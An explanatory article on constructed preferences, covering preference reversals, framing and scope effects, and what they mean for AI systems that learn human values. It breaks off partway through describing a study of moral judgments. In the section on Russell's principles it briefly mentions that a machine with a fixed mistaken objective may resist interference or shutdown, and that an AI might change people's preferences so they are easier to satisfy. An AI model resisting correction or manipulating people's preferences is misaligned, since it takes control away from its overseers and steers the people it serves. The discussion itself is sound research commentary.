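# Constructed preferences and human values that may not exist before they are elicited

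## What it means for a value to exist before anyone asks

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while choosing or answering a question, from whatever considerations are in mind at that moment. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists who study decision making have found that people often form preferences this way instead of recalling them, especially on complex or unfamiliar matters. This matters to anyone who elicits values, which means getting people to express them through a procedure such as a choice, a price, a rating or a conversation. Doctors, economists and survey researchers have long faced this problem. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face it too, because one approach to making AI safe is to build systems that learn what people want and defer to them.

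Suppose an interviewer asks a retired teacher of seventy to imagine living ten more years in which she needs help to wash, dress and leave the house, then asks how many years of independent life she would accept instead. Health economists call this method time trade-off. If she says eight, the analyst divides eight by ten and records that a year of dependent life is worth 0.8 of an independent one to her. She has never considered the question before. She watched her father grow frail, dislikes asking for help and wants to see her grandchildren grow up, but none of this specifies a number of years. She may have held that rate of exchange all along or formed it while answering, and the analyst does the same arithmetic either way. *Reasoning in the valuation of health-related quality of life* reports the complaint that people in such surveys face vague, unfamiliar questions and have little opportunity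 to reflect.

### Three umpires

In 1990 the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler used an old baseball joke to distinguish three views of stated preferences. Three umpires explain how they judge pitches. One calls them as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) opens with Tversky and Thaler's passage.

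The umpire who calls pitches as he sees them represents the view that values exist in the way body temperature does. On this view, the teacher has a rate of exchange between years and independence, but she perceives it imperfectly and her report may be biased, so an interviewer looks for a more accurate way to measure it. The umpire who calls pitches as they are represents the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table, so a plain question is enough. The remaining umpire represents the view that values are constructed. In his view, the teacher had no rate of exchange until the question led her to produce one, and the wording of the question and the form of the answer influenced the result.

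Slovic finds that the research on decision making best fits the view that preferences are constructed. He applies this claim to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, for which people have no "master list" to consult. Even for these options, the umpire joke slightly overstates the case. A pitch follows a definite path whatever the umpire says, and only its status as a ball or a strike depends on his call. Similarly, the teacher comes to the interview with a dislike of dependence and an attachment to her family, though it remains open how far these had settled her answer in advance.

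### From articulated values to basic values

In *Value Elicitation* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff observed that disciplines that elicit values differ in which values they assume people already have, so they run different risks of reading too much or too little into people's answers. At one extreme, some assume that people have articulated values, meaning they already have an opinion on whatever an investigator might ask and need only express it. At the other, some assume that people have only basic values, meaning broad and fairly stable concerns such as health or fairness, and must work out anything more specific when the need arises.

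Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Knowing What You Want*, called it an "article of faith" among students of judgment that careful questioning can bring out a person's opinions even if she has never put them into numbers or words. On this assumption, the elicitation procedure is neutral. But when people do not know what they want, the procedure can confuse them, hint at a correct answer, or push them towards extreme answers by suggesting that their opinions are clearer than they are.

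Fischhoff makes the case for the other end in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006). He argues that people might face too many situations to know what they want in all of them, so they infer specific preferences from basic values and look for cues in a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. His *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (2006) divides an evaluation into four steps: specifying the question, understanding its terms, articulating a value for that question from more general ones, and expressing the value in a public form. The teacher has to decide what "needing help" would mean, weigh it against a longer life, and express the result as a number of years. If she had an articulated value, she would already have done the weighing.

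One person can be at different points of the range for different goods. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) arrange goods by how much experience people have of buying them, from groceries through appliances, cars and homes to clean air, wilderness and endangered species, which people may care about a great deal without having a sum of money in mind. Their evidence includes a 1979 experiment in which Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to rate how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple or fraction of a standard loss. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. If the respondents had held a dollar value for each death, the second group's multiples should have been a hundred times larger, but the two groups' multiples were almost identical. For a death from alcohol, the average was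 0.91 with the larger standard and 0.89 with the smaller, and across all the causes the two sets of averages correlated at 0.94. The groups agreed on which deaths were worse, but the dollar values their answers implied differed by a factor of 100.

Gregory and colleagues grant that other explanations are possible. For example, respondents may have settled on a comfortable range of numbers and ignored the standard, though that would be odd if they had a dollar figure in mind. *Unstable values in lifesaving decisions* similarly notes that although researchers often regard core values as relatively stable, the trade-offs among them are often ill-defined.

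*Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, however, reports little evidence that reflection altered people's preferences about health states, and concludes that a minority of people may develop their preferences during elicitation. This finding is evidence against placing everyone at the basic end. It is weaker evidence that the preferences existed before the first question, since a person can also stand by an answer she worked out ten minutes earlier.

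### What a utility function requires

The standard economic theory of choice belongs at the articulated end. It assumes that a person's preferences are complete, so that for any two options she prefers one or is indifferent between them, and transitive, so that if she prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z. A utility function represents such a ranking by giving every option x a single number u(x), with u(x) > u(y) exactly when she prefers x to y.

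The theory also needs the ranking to stay the same when only the question changes. *Procedure invariance* requires that equivalent ways of eliciting a preference give the same ranking, and *description invariance* requires the same of equivalent descriptions of the options. Slovic illustrates procedure invariance with a comparison from *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988). A pan balance shows which of two objects is heavier, and a sliding scale gives a reading for each object alone. Both instruments put the objects in the same order, which is part of why we can speak of an object's weight.

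Suppose the interviewer offers the teacher a choice between ten years with daily help (A) and eight independent years (B), and she picks B, so that u(B) > u(A). She then rates each option separately out of 100 and gives A the higher score, so that u(A) > u(B). No pair of numbers satisfies both inequalities. The same contradiction follows if she picks B when the interviewer describes A as "losing your independence" but picks A when he describes it as "ten years with daily support". An analyst can restore consistency by giving her a separate utility function for each procedure and each description. But each function then describes the teacher and the question together, and the analyst needs a reason to act on one function rather than another.

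Psychologists have produced many preference reversals, in which people rank the same options in the opposite order when asked in a different but equivalent way. Tversky and colleagues asked "in what sense" preferences and values exist if different procedures produce different orderings.

### Five conditions that look alike

We cannot identify the cause of a reversal, a long hesitation or a change of mind a week later from that behavior alone. At least five conditions can produce an answer like the teacher's.

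| Condition | What is true before the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A value the person knows | She has a ranking and can state it | A lifelong vegetarian declines the steak |
| A value she holds but cannot state | She has a ranking that guides her choices, but no words or numbers for it | A man always takes the quieter of two flats and cannot explain why |
| A value reported with noise | She has a ranking, and her answers scatter around it | A tea drinker presses the coffee button one morning in ten |
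| An incomplete preference | She neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them | After months of thought a graduate ranks neither law nor music above the other, and does not find them equal |
| An unformed value | She has no settled ranking, though broader values bear on the matter | The teacher cares about independence and about a long life, and has never set one against the other |

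Researchers in machine learning usually treat inconsistent choices as noise. The most common model, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c grows with the exponential of its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and as β rises she comes closer to choosing the best option every time. With two options and β set to 1, if she picks A 73 per cent of the time, the model assigns A a value one unit higher than B. It would fit just as well if she had no ranking and picked whichever option's advantages were mentioned first, and 73 per cent of the questions mentioned A's first. If she picks each option half the time, the model treats her as indifferent, even if she is torn or new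 to the subject.

Indifference is a much more definite state than incompleteness, because a small bonus on either side settles the choice for an indifferent person but may not settle it for the graduate. An incomplete preference is also not necessarily a defect that more thought would fix. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that people have no general, utility-like scale on which they can value every option. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, suggested that people have many incommensurable goals, so their rankings may be partial, and perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized".

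Like the graduate, someone with an unformed value has no ranking when asked, but more thought might produce one. An hour's conversation might give the teacher a firm view, whereas the graduate has already had that conversation many times and still has no ranking.

### Three readings of "preference"

Whether the teacher's value existed also depends on what a preference is. Economists in the revealed-preference tradition derive what people prefer from what they choose. Their approach extends easily to treating a preference as a disposition to choose, which can exist before any choice is made, just as a glass is fragile before it breaks. On this reading, an unasked question has an answer as long as there is a fact about what the person would choose, and there usually is. But what the teacher would choose can depend on how she is asked. If she would pick B in a side-by-side choice but favour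 A when rating them separately, she has two dispositions, and her behaviour alone gives no reason to count one rather than the other as her preference. *Preferences as fairness judgments*, a review of preference elicitation in health policy, questions whether people have stable rankings at all, partly because constructing a complete ranking that holds in every context is a heavy cognitive burden.

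A preference might instead be a mental state, such as a stored ranking or a standing feeling towards one option. A question nobody has asked then has an answer only if the person is already in that state, and many such questions have no answer. Arithmetic shows how much this differs from the dispositional reading. Most adults with a pencil would answer 408 if asked for 17 times 24, so they have the disposition, but hardly anyone has the figure in memory. Multiplication has one correct result, but the teacher's basic values may not fix any particular number of years, so two equally careful derivations could give different answers.

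On the remaining reading, a person's preference is what she would endorse on reflection. She can therefore choose against her own values, as when she agrees to an operation in a panic and later regrets it. She can also have a preference before anyone asks about it, even if nothing in her mind yet corresponds to it, as long as reflection would lead her to one conclusion. If her conclusion would depend on which argument she heard first, or on which of her children she talked to, then there are several candidate answers and reflection does not determine which one is her preference.

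### What an AI that learns preferences takes for granted

These distinctions matter whenever one party acts on another's preferences. Slovic reports an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about doctors who leave the decision to the patient out of respect for the patient's autonomy. MacLean argued that this usual rationale fails if informing patients, framing the options and eliciting a response all help to construct the preference. Doctors are then helping to make the preference they were supposed to respect, and have to do so consciously and without dominating the patient.

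An AI system that learns preferences is in a similar position. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed three principles for such systems in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and Russell restates them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
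3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell proposes the second principle because people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a fixed but mistaken objective may resist interference. A machine that is uncertain about the objective has an incentive to defer to people, even by letting them switch it off.

An assistance game makes the principles precise. In the simplest version a human and a robot act in the same environment, and the robot's task is to maximise the human's payoff function, which the human knows and the robot does not. The robot begins with a prior probability for each possible payoff function θ. After observing a human action a, it updates by Bayes' rule:

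P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ)

The calculation assumes there is something to learn, because it treats one value of θ as the true one. The first principle requires a true θ for the robot to maximise. The second treats the robot's uncertainty as ignorance of a fact, and the third treats behaviour as evidence of a preference that existed before the behaviour.

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses about the teacher, that she puts independence first or that she puts length of life first. It gives them equal probability and expects a person of either kind to give answers that match her ranking 80 per cent of the time. But she has formed no view, and she goes along with whichever consideration the robot mentions first. If the robot mentions independence first in three questions, each answer multiplies the odds by four (0.8 divided by 0.2). The odds reach 64 to 1, and the robot is more than 98 per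 cent confident that she puts independence first. If it had mentioned length of life first each time, it would have become equally confident that she puts length of life first. It could never conclude from her answers that she had no ranking, because its prior left that possibility out.

Russell allows for part of this. He notes that the robot's presence affects what the human does, and he cites versions of the game for people who are imperfectly rational and for people who do not know their own preferences. But not knowing a preference is different from not having one. He also lists the plasticity of preferences among the open problems, including how to keep an AI from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. An unformed value raises a prior problem, because the AI has no original preference to preserve.

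Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also find this assumption outside assistance games, in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a reward function to people's judgments of a system's output. Both methods assume that people approximately maximise some reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that AI researchers should model that process.

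How well Russell's proposal handles unformed values depends on what "preference" means. If preferences are dispositions to choose, the robot nearly always has something to learn, but its choice of question partly determines what it learns. If they are mental states, the robot can learn the vegetarian's and the tea drinker's preferences, but the teacher has no preference about her trade-off for it to learn. If they are what people would endorse on reflection, the teacher may well have one, but her answer today is poor evidence of it, and the robot would also have to learn which ways of reflecting she accepts as her own.

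## Checking whether an answer survives a change in how the question is put

A test of procedure invariance can check whether a person already ranks two options by eliciting her preference in two equivalent ways and comparing the rankings. The interviewer could ask the retired teacher to choose between ten years with daily help and eight years of independence, talk about other things for a while, and then ask her to rate each option out of 100. If she gives the option she rejected the higher rating, either his way of asking affected at least one answer or she made a mistake.

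Researchers can separate these explanations across a group by predicting the direction of the reversals. Suppose everyone has a firm ranking but errs one time in ten on each task. Of the people who prefer A, 9 per cent (0.9 × 0.1) will choose A and then price B higher, and another 9 per cent will choose B by mistake and then price A higher. The same holds for people who prefer B, so the two kinds of reversal are equally common. Errors that are equally frequent in both tasks therefore cannot produce a large surplus of one kind.

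### The casino gambles

In 1968, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's choices between gambles depended mainly on the chances of winning and losing, whereas their buying and selling prices depended mainly on the amounts of money. They therefore predicted that for some pairs of gambles, a person would choose one but put a higher price on the other. They confirmed this in three experiments with college students, reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971).

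They then repeated the experiment with people gambling their own money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, describe a game that a professional dealer ran for ten weeks on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Forty-four volunteers, seven of them casino dealers, completed 53 games. Each player bought 250 chips and decided what a chip was worth, usually five or ten cents. One pair of bets looked like this:

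- **Safer bet:** 11 chances in 12 to win 12 chips, 1 chance in 12 to lose 24
- **Long shot:** 2 chances in 12 to win 79 chips, 10 chances in 12 to lose 5

A bet's expected value is the average result over many plays, and it is the same for both:

Safer bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips

Long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 158/12 − 50/12 = 9 chips

Players first chose between the bets in each pair. Later they saw each bet alone and stated the lowest price at which they would sell it. The dealer then spun a roulette wheel to set an offer. If the offer was at least the player's price, he sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise he played it. This procedure rewards honesty, because a player who values a bet at 9 chips but asks for 12 will miss an offer of 10, and if he asks for 6 he may have to sell for 7.

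Players chose the two bets about equally often, but they gave the long shot the higher price about 88 per cent of the time. Among those who chose the safer bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the long shot. The results for all ten pairs of favourable bets were similar:

| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet (229 cases) | 44 | 185 |
| Chose the long shot (255 cases) | 25 | 230 |

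The predicted reversal occurred in 81 per cent of the cases where it could, and the opposite reversal in 10 per cent. Of the 33 players who could show both kinds, 28 had a higher rate of the predicted kind, so the difference was not due to a few erratic players.

Players might have asked for high prices out of a bargaining habit, or because they wanted to keep and play the bets. To check this, Lichtenstein and Slovic included mirror-image bets that lose money on average. Inflated prices would have made the predicted reversal less likely for these bets, but it still occurred in 76 per cent of the possible cases, compared with 20 per cent for the opposite reversal. This part of the evidence is less secure because they had to leave out 182 of the 530 pairs of responses, mostly cases in which a player priced one bet as good and the other as bad.

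A player who answers this way can lose money without ever gambling. Suppose he prefers the safer bet but prices it at 8 chips and the long shot at 14. Under the dealer's instructions, these are the amounts at which he values the chips and the bet equally.

1. The dealer sells him the long shot for 14 chips.
2. The dealer offers to swap it for the safer bet, and he accepts because he prefers that one.
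3. The dealer buys the safer bet back for 8 chips.

He now has no bet and six fewer chips, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. Economists call such a person a money pump. Slovic reports that some participants in the 1971 study kept to their answers and could have gone on paying this way. An AI agent trading on someone's behalf could run the same cycle by accident if it used that person's stated prices to buy and sell and their choices to swap.

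### Attempts to make the effect disappear

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), using experiments they described as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including that participants behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott added special incentives, controlled for income and task order, let participants say they were indifferent, tested for bargaining, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, reversals remained common. They wrote that the inconsistency was deeper than a lack of transitivity and suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort" lay behind even simple choices.

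Other economists tried stronger measures. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) raised the payoffs and gave the two bets different expected values, so that choosing wrongly had a cost, and still found a substantial share of reversals. Reilly (1982) put the money on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses, which lowered the rate somewhat but left many reversals. Reversals did eventually disappear in market experiments with repetition, feedback and penalties, including those reported in Cox and Grether's *The preference reversal phenomenon*. Even so, low stakes and careless answers do not explain the original results.

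### Circular preferences or a faulty price

A reversal might have two quite different causes. Let H stand for the bet with the high probability of winning and L for the long shot, and let C(H) and C(L) be the prices a person puts on them. She chooses H over L, but C(L) is greater than C(H). If each price is truly worth the same to her as the bet, her preferences form a circle, where ~ means indifference and > means preference:

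C(H) ~ H > L ~ C(L) > C(H)

So either her preferences are intransitive, or at least one price does not match what she would choose. The difference matters to anyone trying to learn her values. Someone with circular preferences could still have a definite answer to every comparison and give the same answers to equivalent questions, although no utility function would fit those answers. But if a price does not match her choice, her answer depends on how the question is put.

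Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two causes by adding a sum of cash, X. Participants priced both bets and also chose between every pair among H, L and X. The analysis covered reversals in which X lay between the two prices. For example, suppose a woman prices L at $14 and H at $8, and X is $11. Her prices imply that she would take L over $11, and $11 over H. Her actual choices between the bets and the cash show where the inconsistency arises:

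| Her choices involving the cash | Combined with her choice of H over L | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| L over X, and X over H | L > X > H > L | Her preferences are circular |
| X over L, and X over H | X > H > L | She priced L too high |
| L over X, and H over X | H > L > X | She priced H too low |
| X over L, and H over X | H > X > L | She priced L too high and H too low |

Participants reversed at the usual rate of 40 to 50 per cent. Only 10 per cent of the reversals were intransitive, and the other 90 per cent violated procedure invariance. This counted against economists' theories that explained reversals by giving up transitivity. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. "Overpricing" here means only that the price was too high to match the person's choices, not that the choices show her true preference.

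The diagnosis also counts against another explanation of the casino results, that nearly everyone preferred the long shot and priced it accurately but chose almost at random. This explanation arises because players' choices were a poor guide to their prices. They priced the long shot higher in 81 per cent of the cases in which they had rejected it and in 90 per cent of those in which they had chosen it. If the explanation were right, participants in the 1990 experiment should have taken the long shot over the cash at least half the time, since even tossing a coin would produce that rate, but in the majority of reversals they took the cash.

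Some economists give randomness a smaller role. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to a combination of response mode and random choice, and Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) also study reversals assuming that preferences are probabilistic. On Collins and James's account, some reversals may be slips, but the form of the answer still matters.

### Why a price favours the bigger prize

Tversky and colleagues explained the overpricing with the compatibility hypothesis, which holds that a feature of an option gets more weight when it matches the form of the answer. A prize in dollars is easier to use in setting a dollar price than a probability, which has to be converted first. Asking for a price may also draw attention to the prize. A person may start from the amount she could win and adjust it downwards for the risk, usually by too little.

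Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, found the same effect in predictions, where personal values were not at issue. They gave 77 students the same two facts about each of twelve large companies: its market value in dollars in 1986 and its rank by profit in 1987. Half the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the others predicted its rank by market value. Both groups had a $75 prize for accuracy. In pairs of companies where one had the higher 1986 market value and the other had the better profit rank, the students predicting dollars favoured the company with the higher market value 72 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for those predicting ranks.

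One test of the compatibility explanation replaced the money prizes in some gambles with goods such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. If preference reversals occur because prizes and prices are both in dollars, they should be less common when the prizes are not. The rate fell from 41 per cent with money prizes to 24 per cent with the other prizes. Compatibility therefore seems to explain a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

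The effect also occurs without risk. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Seventy-four per cent chose the earlier payment, but 75 per cent put a higher immediate cash price on the later one. The larger sum again gained weight when people had to answer in dollars. If the same holds for the teacher, asking her to answer in years may give length of life more weight than asking her to choose would.

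### Choosing and matching

Asking people to choose between options introduces its own bias. In experiments that Slovic published in 1975, participants first adjusted pairs of options until they considered them equally good. The options included baseball players with different batting averages and home-run totals, and typists with different speeds and accuracy. When participants later had to choose between the two options in a pair, they tended to take the one that was better on the more important feature, rather than splitting evenly.

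People give the more important feature more weight when they choose between two options than when they match them by filling in a number that makes the two equally attractive. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) named this the prominence effect. In one test, people chose between two highway safety programmes, and 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. The more protective programme cost $55 million, so the researchers inferred that anyone who filled in a lower cost for it, for example $40 million, would reject it at $55 million. By this inference, only 4 per cent favoured the more protective programme.

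This happens because people can settle a choice with a reason that is easy to find and defend, such as "it saves more lives", whereas matching requires them to decide how much money a life saved is worth. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found a similar divide with other procedures. People favoured the option that was better on the main feature more often when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one than when they matched options or gave money equivalents. Ratings fell in between.

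Both effects helped Irwin and colleagues (1993) predict preference reversals between cleaner air and a better computer. They expected people to choose cleaner air because there are nobler reasons for it, but to put a higher price on the computer because they are used to seeing computers with price tags. Forty-one per cent of respondents did this. A system would record opposite preferences for these respondents depending on whether it learned only from their choices or only from their prices.

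### The same facts in other words

Researchers can test description invariance by changing the wording of a question while keeping the procedure fixed. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that preferences often change when the same problem is described differently.

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues tested whether people's choice of treatment depends on how its results are described. They asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some participants saw the results as chances of living and others as chances of dying. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures described survival. According to the statistics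 column *Puzzle*, 84 per cent of physicians chose surgery when they read that 90 per cent of patients survive the first month, but only 50 per cent chose it when they read that 10 per cent die in that month.

Each physician saw only one version, so no one was observed reversing a choice. But if the versions were assigned at random, the gap of 34 percentage points means that at least about a third of physicians would choose surgery under one description and not the other. Their medical training makes unfamiliarity with percentages an unlikely explanation.

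McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery was more attractive when they named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of cumulative probabilities. These results are weaker evidence against description invariance, because the name of a treatment gives people extra information and life expectancy doesn't show when deaths occur. Even the survival and mortality wordings may not be equivalent in conversation, since a patient might reasonably take a doctor's decision to mention survival as encouragement. An interviewer can reduce this problem by explaining that the wording was chosen at random.

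### When more of a good barely changes the price

Scope tests, by contrast, check whether people's answers change as much as they should when researchers change the amount of a good. The main evidence comes from contingent valuation, in which economists ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a protected wilderness. US courts have accepted the method as a standard for assessing environmental damage.

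The amount people say they would pay for a public good often barely changes when the question offers much more of it. Gregory and colleagues cite a finding by Kahneman and Knetsch that Toronto residents would pay almost as much to maintain fishing in a small area of Ontario as in all the province's lakes. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, reviews many similar results. In a large survey by McFadden, people would pay only 57 per cent more to preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one. At that rate, someone who would pay $100 for one area would pay $157 for all 57, or less than $3 each. Multiplying the single-area figure by 57 would give $5,700.

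In Diamond, Hausman and Leonard (1993), people who valued the protection of three areas together offered little or no more than people who valued one. To check whether this was because the first area matters most and the rest add little, Diamond, Hausman and Leonard had some people assume that one or two areas were already protected and state what they would pay to protect another. Their answers were as high as those for the first area, which is evidence against that explanation.

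Defenders of the surveys argue that insensitivity does not always mean faulty measurement, and that better surveys are more sensitive. In 1993 a panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended asking people whether they would pay a given amount, since yes-or-no decisions are more familiar than naming a sum. But McFadden also tried this format, and the difference between what people would pay for one area and for 57 shrank to 34 per cent. People were willing to pay more for one area than for three that included it. Economists have also argued that people can value a whole even if they cannot value its parts. Gregory and colleagues object that people simplify more as a decision becomes more complex, so the value they give the whole is less trustworthy than the values they give the parts.

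The surveys do better on other checks. Gregory and colleagues report that survey answers roughly match market prices where those exist, and that different methods of valuing natural resources, such as surveys and estimates based on travel costs, agree to within about 50 per cent. This is evidence that the answers contain some information about what people would pay, at least for goods like those.

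Researchers also disagree about why people give these insensitive answers. Kahneman and Knetsch suggested that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing, which is much the same for one lake as for many. Baron doubts that this is the whole explanation, because people are also insensitive when they only rate the importance of a good, and when the good is a safety device for their own car. In one study of such devices, people would pay only 20 per cent more for a risk reduction three times as large. Gregory and colleagues think the respondents may have had no well-defined monetary value to report.

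### What lies beneath a reversal

A reversal that doesn't come from a slip or from circular preferences proves that at least one of the two answers depends on the procedure, but not which one. The casino player might have a real preference for the safer bet and be bad at setting prices, or a real preference for the long shot and be too easily swayed by good odds. He might also have no ranking of the two bets, only a general liking for money and dislike of losing. Adding a choice that involves cash doesn't determine which explanation is right, because that choice may be biased in the same way as the first.

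Slovic's writings contain both readings. In 1972 he and Lichtenstein wrote that the strain of combining different kinds of information can lead a person to use shortcuts that "do an injustice to his underlying system of values", which assumes that such a system exists. By 1995 he took reversals as evidence that people construct their preferences, though the same casino results fit either view.

Baron gives a reason not to conclude that people lack values just because they construct their answers. Someone may care about the lives of wild animals but not know how many sea otters an oil spill kills, or how badly it harms the survivors. To answer a survey she has to guess, and the wording may influence her guess. Her answer is then constructed and unstable, even though she already had a stable concern for the animals. Better information might lead her to a steadier answer.

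Passing the test is not conclusive either. The teacher might work out an answer when she first has to choose, then remember it and rate the options to match. Two procedures may also agree because they share a bias. If both ask for answers in years, people may give extra weight to length of life in both. Researchers can reduce the first problem by separating the questions in time or putting them to different groups, and the second by asking for answers in different units. Even then, two people who construct their answers from the same considerations may agree without either having had the preference beforehand.

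## Telling an absent value from a hidden, noisy or weak one

Suppose an interviewer asks the retired teacher the same question twice, and she picks the eight independent years on Monday and the ten years with daily help on Friday. Two answers are too few to show why she changed, but the interviewer can find out by asking more questions and changing the right things between them.

### Asking the same people again

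In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of panel surveys in which interviewers repeatedly asked the same Americans the same questions between 1956 and 1960. On several political issues, a person's earlier answer did little to predict their later one. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion on these issues and answered almost at random. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes.

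The spacing of the interviews helped Converse rule out gradual changes of opinion. If people slowly revise their opinions, their answers should match less well after four years than after two. If some respondents have firm opinions and the rest answer at random, the length of the gap should not matter, and it made almost no difference on the issue that best fitted his account. But vague questions could also produce low correlations between interviews, because a person with a firm opinion may interpret the same question differently each time.

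Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review later survey research on the problem. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers. Answers with no opinion behind them, called non-attitudes, also fail to predict what people do and are inconsistent with the same people's answers to related questions. Checking for these two signs is useful because "I don't know" is only a rough filter. People who have an opinion may choose it to save effort, while some who have none may still answer to look informed.

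### Ratings that train language models

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people score or compare a model's replies. They write a person's preference about an item as θ ∈ {0, 1, ∅}, where 0 and 1 stand for preferring one reply or the other and ∅ stands for having no preference. The robot's prior in the earlier example left out this third possibility.

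A single answer cannot reveal ∅, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests that compare several answers from one person:

- **Temporal consistency:** does she rate the same item alike on different occasions?
- **Framing consistency:** does she rate items alike when only the wording differs?
- **Order consistency:** does her choice stay the same when two replies swap places?
- **Cross-item consistency:** do her answers to different questions about one value fit together?

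They ran versions of the temporal and framing tests on two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies, and Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. They sorted these cases into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference and answers because the task requires it | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" scores 10, 50 and 100 |
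| Constructed preference: the person forms a judgment from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the person misunderstands the task or does not read | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the question scores 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference that has not settled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scores 63 and 85 |

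These percentages describe 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected for being inconsistent, so they cannot be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. The researchers also relied on judgment to sort the cases, leaning towards "non-attitude" when they could not think of a plausible preference about the content. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, went into that category, and none of the 18 cases with subjective, value-laden or task-based content did. They take this pattern as support for the categories, but the support is weak because content was one of the things they sorted by. They also acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical behaviour.

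Inattention is a serious rival explanation. A bored person moving a slider could rate the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. This reply is weaker for greetings, because someone who reads carefully elsewhere has little reason to take care with them.

The framing test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. On pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 17 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The researchers class this as a constructed preference, though someone who did not recognise the technical terms in one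 version might also rate the two so differently.

The more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Random errors around a shared opinion would not produce such a one-sided gap. Part of the gap could come from the limits of the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of requests. A developer's choice of whose ratings to keep therefore matters, but the flipped verdicts do not establish that the consistent raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a trained model.

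None of the four tests can detect when raters interpret a term differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass, and averaging their scores will still mix two judgments. Researchers can find this out only by asking the raters what they meant or comparing the patterns in their answers.

### Moral judgments that shift between sessions

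In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight facts described each patient, such as the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and years of life the transplant would add. The analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session. To make the repeats harder to recognise, the researchers reordered the facts and varied which side of the screen each patient appeared on.

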